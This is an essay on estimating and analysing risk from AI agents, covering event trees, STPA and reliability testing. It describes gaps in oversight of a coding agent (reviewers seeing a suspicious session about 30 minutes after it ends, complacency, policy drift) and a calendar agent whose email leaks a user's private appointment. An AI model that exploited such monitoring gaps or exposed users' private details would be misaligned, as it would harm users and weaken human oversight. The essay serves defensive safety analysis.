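The total cannot be lower than the second term. New safeguards that cut the calculated risk to one in a billion would reduce the total only to 1.0 in 100,000. Checking the analysis well enough to halve the chance of a flaw would reduce the total to 0.6 in 100,000.

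A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study they cite found errors, mostly from rounding and copying, in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

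Ord and colleagues look for flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation. In an agent's event tree, a flawed theory might be that agents behave the same way in tests as in real use. A flawed model might omit the agent's access to the backups. A flawed calculation might multiply a propensity per session by a count of tool calls. Using AI to help draw the tree adds another source of error. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines tools of this kind and lists hazards such as a tool emailing its report before anyone has resolved the errors in it.

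One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but reply that when the calculated risk is tiny, almost any other value is higher. In an extreme case reported in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the physics must be vastly greater.

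The correction matters much less for ordinary agent incidents. In the worked example, where agents might delete a company's data, the estimate is 0.17 severe losses a year. A 1% chance that the true figure is 1 a year raises the estimate only to 0.18. The correction matters more when someone claims that a severe loss is nearly impossible.

A second analysis helps if its flaws are independent of those in the first. In the illustration, both would then be flawed in only 1 of 10,000 cases, and the total risk would fall to about 1.1 in a million. But two teams that have read the same incident reports may well overlook the same path.

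### Accidents without a broken part

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component. Software doesn't wear out, but it can do exactly what its designers intended and still cause harm, because they intended the wrong thing or didn't foresee how it would interact with its surroundings.

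Leveson proposed an accident model based on this idea in the early 2000s. As *From Silos to Systems* (2024) recounts, Leveson and Thomas then developed it into a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, describe four steps:

1. Decide which losses are unacceptable and which states of the system could lead to them.
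2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part of the system, by which actions, and with what feedback.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe. It might be missing when needed, harmful when given, badly timed, or stopped too soon or continued too long.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action, or stop a correct action from having its effect.

An example from Doshi and colleagues suits the method. A calendar agent can list events, change them and send emails. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a work meeting. The agent asks whether to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and reveals the appointment.

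In step 1, the losses are colleagues learning something private or missing the change of time. In step 2, the user controls the agent by approving or refusing its proposal, and the agent controls the calendar and the email. The user's only feedback is the prompt, which includes the new time but nothing about the email. The table shows step 3 for the user's approval. Only the second row comes from Doshi and colleagues' example. The others come from applying the same questions to the same agent.

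| How the approval could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The user doesn't answer, so the clash remains and nobody warns the colleagues |
| Harmful when given | The user approves the new time, and the agent's email reveals the appointment |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent asks only after sending the email |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent treats one "yes" as permission to send emails about later changes |

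Step 4 explains the leak. The user answered the question correctly, the calendar changed, and the email arrived, all without a malfunction. But the prompt did not show the user the dangerous part of the plan.

An analyst with an event tree would probably ask how often users approve dangerous actions, and might recommend that users be more careful. But even a perfectly careful user would have agreed to move the meeting. STPA leads the analyst to the missing feedback, and so to a different remedy, such as showing the user the email before sending it. Timing also matters, because asking after an irreversible action informs the user but gives them no control (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026).

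The agent's tree also treats every blocked action as safe. In this example, a guardrail that blocked all emails would prevent the leak, but colleagues would turn up at the wrong time. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose two rules that software outside the agent would enforce: no email may contain details that are private from its recipient, and every change to an event must be followed by an email to each attendee. When they tested the rules in a mathematical model, the checker found no leaks in the sequences it explored, and ordinary rescheduling still worked. It had quickly found leaks without the rules. The result depends on the tools labeling private information correctly.

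Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a larger case, a coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. In their reconstruction, a person ordinarily has to approve any command not on a preapproved list, and an automatic monitor refers suspicious sessions to reviewers. With help from a language model, the researchers produced about 250 loss scenarios and grouped them into about 30 patterns.

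In one pattern, the monitor, the reviewer and the stop command may all work, but the safety team sends the command only after the harm has happened. Public documents suggest that a reviewer sees a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ends. A miss rate measured by asking reviewers to judge past sessions would not include that delay.

In another pattern, a reviewer stops checking closely because the agent has a good record. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents can make people worse at oversight, and that training may reinforce the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable, because people can't approve every action in a long job. That is sensible, but a company that relaxes its requirements can't keep using the miss rate it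 measured under the stricter ones.

Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method to study how ordinary work can weaken several barriers at once. One set of policies governs the agent's permissions, the monitor's thresholds and the review rules. Over months, staff grant exceptions and remove alerts that have never caught anything. Each decision is reasonable but reduces protection. An event tree represents this poorly because no single event starts the decline.

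STPA gives no frequencies. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings, because the operating data are not public and invented probabilities would look better founded than they were. They also expect different analysts to find different hazards. *From Silos to Systems* adds that people disagree about which effects of AI count as harm, so even step 1 can be contentious.

A company with 30 patterns and no probabilities still has to decide which to fix first. An event tree can help because its branches can represent more than broken parts. "The prompt omits the email" can be a branch once someone has thought of it. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios can't support decisions about trade-offs without estimates, and that estimates alone give an incomplete picture. It makes sense to look for paths with STPA first, then use an event tree to compare the ones that have a clear starting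 point.

### Complexity and long service

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody expects. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's structure, not because they are common. Extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding complexity.

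Agents fit this description fairly well. They combine tools that nobody designed to work together, and automated systems may pass on a harmful change before a reviewer sees it. But companies can loosen the coupling, for example by keeping deleted data recoverable for a week so that staff have time to notice the mistake. They can't use Perrow's theory to estimate how often such accidents will happen, since complexity and coupling are hard to measure.

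Another sociologist, John Downer, asks why airliners are so reliable if nobody can prove it in advance. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer argues that the reliability comes from long service with stable designs, not from the calculations in certification documents. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly them for millions of hours, and investigators learn from each crash. On this view, the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours mostly describes what the industry has achieved through experience.

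Agents could soon have as much operating experience as aircraft, but not the same stability. The Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by the time of *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). A popular agent could complete that many sessions much faster, but those sessions might involve several models, with different tools and guardrails. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025) contrasts older automation, which kept the performance engineers had approved, with AI systems that learn and adapt. Even an agent that learns nothing between releases changes when its developer replaces the model.

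Experience with one model is only weak evidence about the next. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. They also calculate that, for someone who starts with no opinion, a developer's n successes in a row imply a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2) that its next product will succeed. If five models met a safety target, the chance that the sixth will miss it is still one in seven by this formula.

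Companies can still build confidence in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* explains that a new type of aircraft initially needs only enough evidence to cover its first few months, when few are flying. If there are no failures in that time, that record supports flying a larger fleet in the next period. A company could likewise start an agent on reversible jobs for a few users and expand from there. When it changes the model, it should return to an earlier stage, possibly the first.

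### How many failure-free runs?

The rule behind the three billion flight hours for an airliner also applies to software. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below some limit, testers need about 3 divided by that limit in failure-free runs. For 99% confidence, they need about 4.6 divided by the limit:

| Limit on failures per run | Failure-free runs for 95% confidence | Failure-free runs for 99% confidence |
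|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) gives the same figure for one in a million at 99% confidence, and suggests that many small embedded programs can easily complete millions of tests. If each run of an agent took ten minutes, for example, 3 million runs would take 57 years, or three weeks with 1,000 copies running in parallel. Three billion runs would take those 1,000 copies 57 years, and the model would be out of use long before they finished.

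In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued against testing for such small probabilities. They considered flight software with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running continuously, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough, because the remaining bugs appear more and more rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

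Littlewood and Strigini also put the limit in terms of past experience. Someone with no prior opinion who sees a program run for a time t₀ without failure should give it this chance of running for a further time t:

P(no failure for a further t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. The chance of another 9,000 is 10%.

An event tree seems to avoid the problem by dividing it into parts. Suppose a company wants to show that an agent makes a harmful attempt that gets past the guardrail in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs. Testing the whole system takes 300,000 failure-free runs. Testing the parts separately seems to take only 3,000 runs to show that the agent makes a harmful attempt in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, and 300 caught attempts to show that the guardrail misses fewer than 1 in 100.

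The saving disappears if the 300 attempts have to be the agent's own. An agent that makes an attempt in 1 of every 1,000 runs needs 300,000 runs to make 300. Testers can write artificial attempts instead, but they must then assume that the guardrail catches real ones at least as often. Butler and Finelli raised the same difficulty about backup software. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are extremely rare takes as much testing as showing that a single program's failures are.

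A limited number of tests can't show that a guardrail is nearly perfect, but most of the probabilities in an agent's event tree are large enough to measure usefully. A few hundred tests can distinguish a guardrail that misses 1% of attempts from one that misses 10%, provided the attempts resemble those in real use.

### Numbers that justify a decision already made

A tree's result can be more precise than the knowledge behind it. In *Beyond the Triplet*, Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) accept that probability is essential to risk analysis but argue that it can't determine which harms matter, where the system's boundary lies or how much risk is tolerable. People make those choices before and after the calculation. Troxell and colleagues also warn that risk assessment can become a compliance exercise, or even help a company promote a system whose dangers nobody understands well.

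An agent's event tree leaves plenty of room to choose inputs that produce a desired result. In the worked example, the lowest published miss rate for Claude Code's permission check gives 0.10 severe losses a year, and the highest gives 1.38. A manager who has already decided to release the agent and needs a figure below 0.2 can pick a real measurement that supports the decision without making any error in the arithmetic.

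Companies can make this harder by choosing the acceptable limit and the test set before anyone sees the results. They can also have someone outside the product team select the inputs, and report the whole range. These steps don't replace judgement about what the tree omits, so companies should record, with the decision, who considered those omissions and what they concluded.

Leaving out the number doesn't remove the bias, since a manager can call a risk "low" without any calculation. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI risk with the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, when engineers who warned of danger had no large statistical trials to support them. It argues that rough, disputed probabilities from experts are unavoidable when people must choose, because doing nothing is also a choice.
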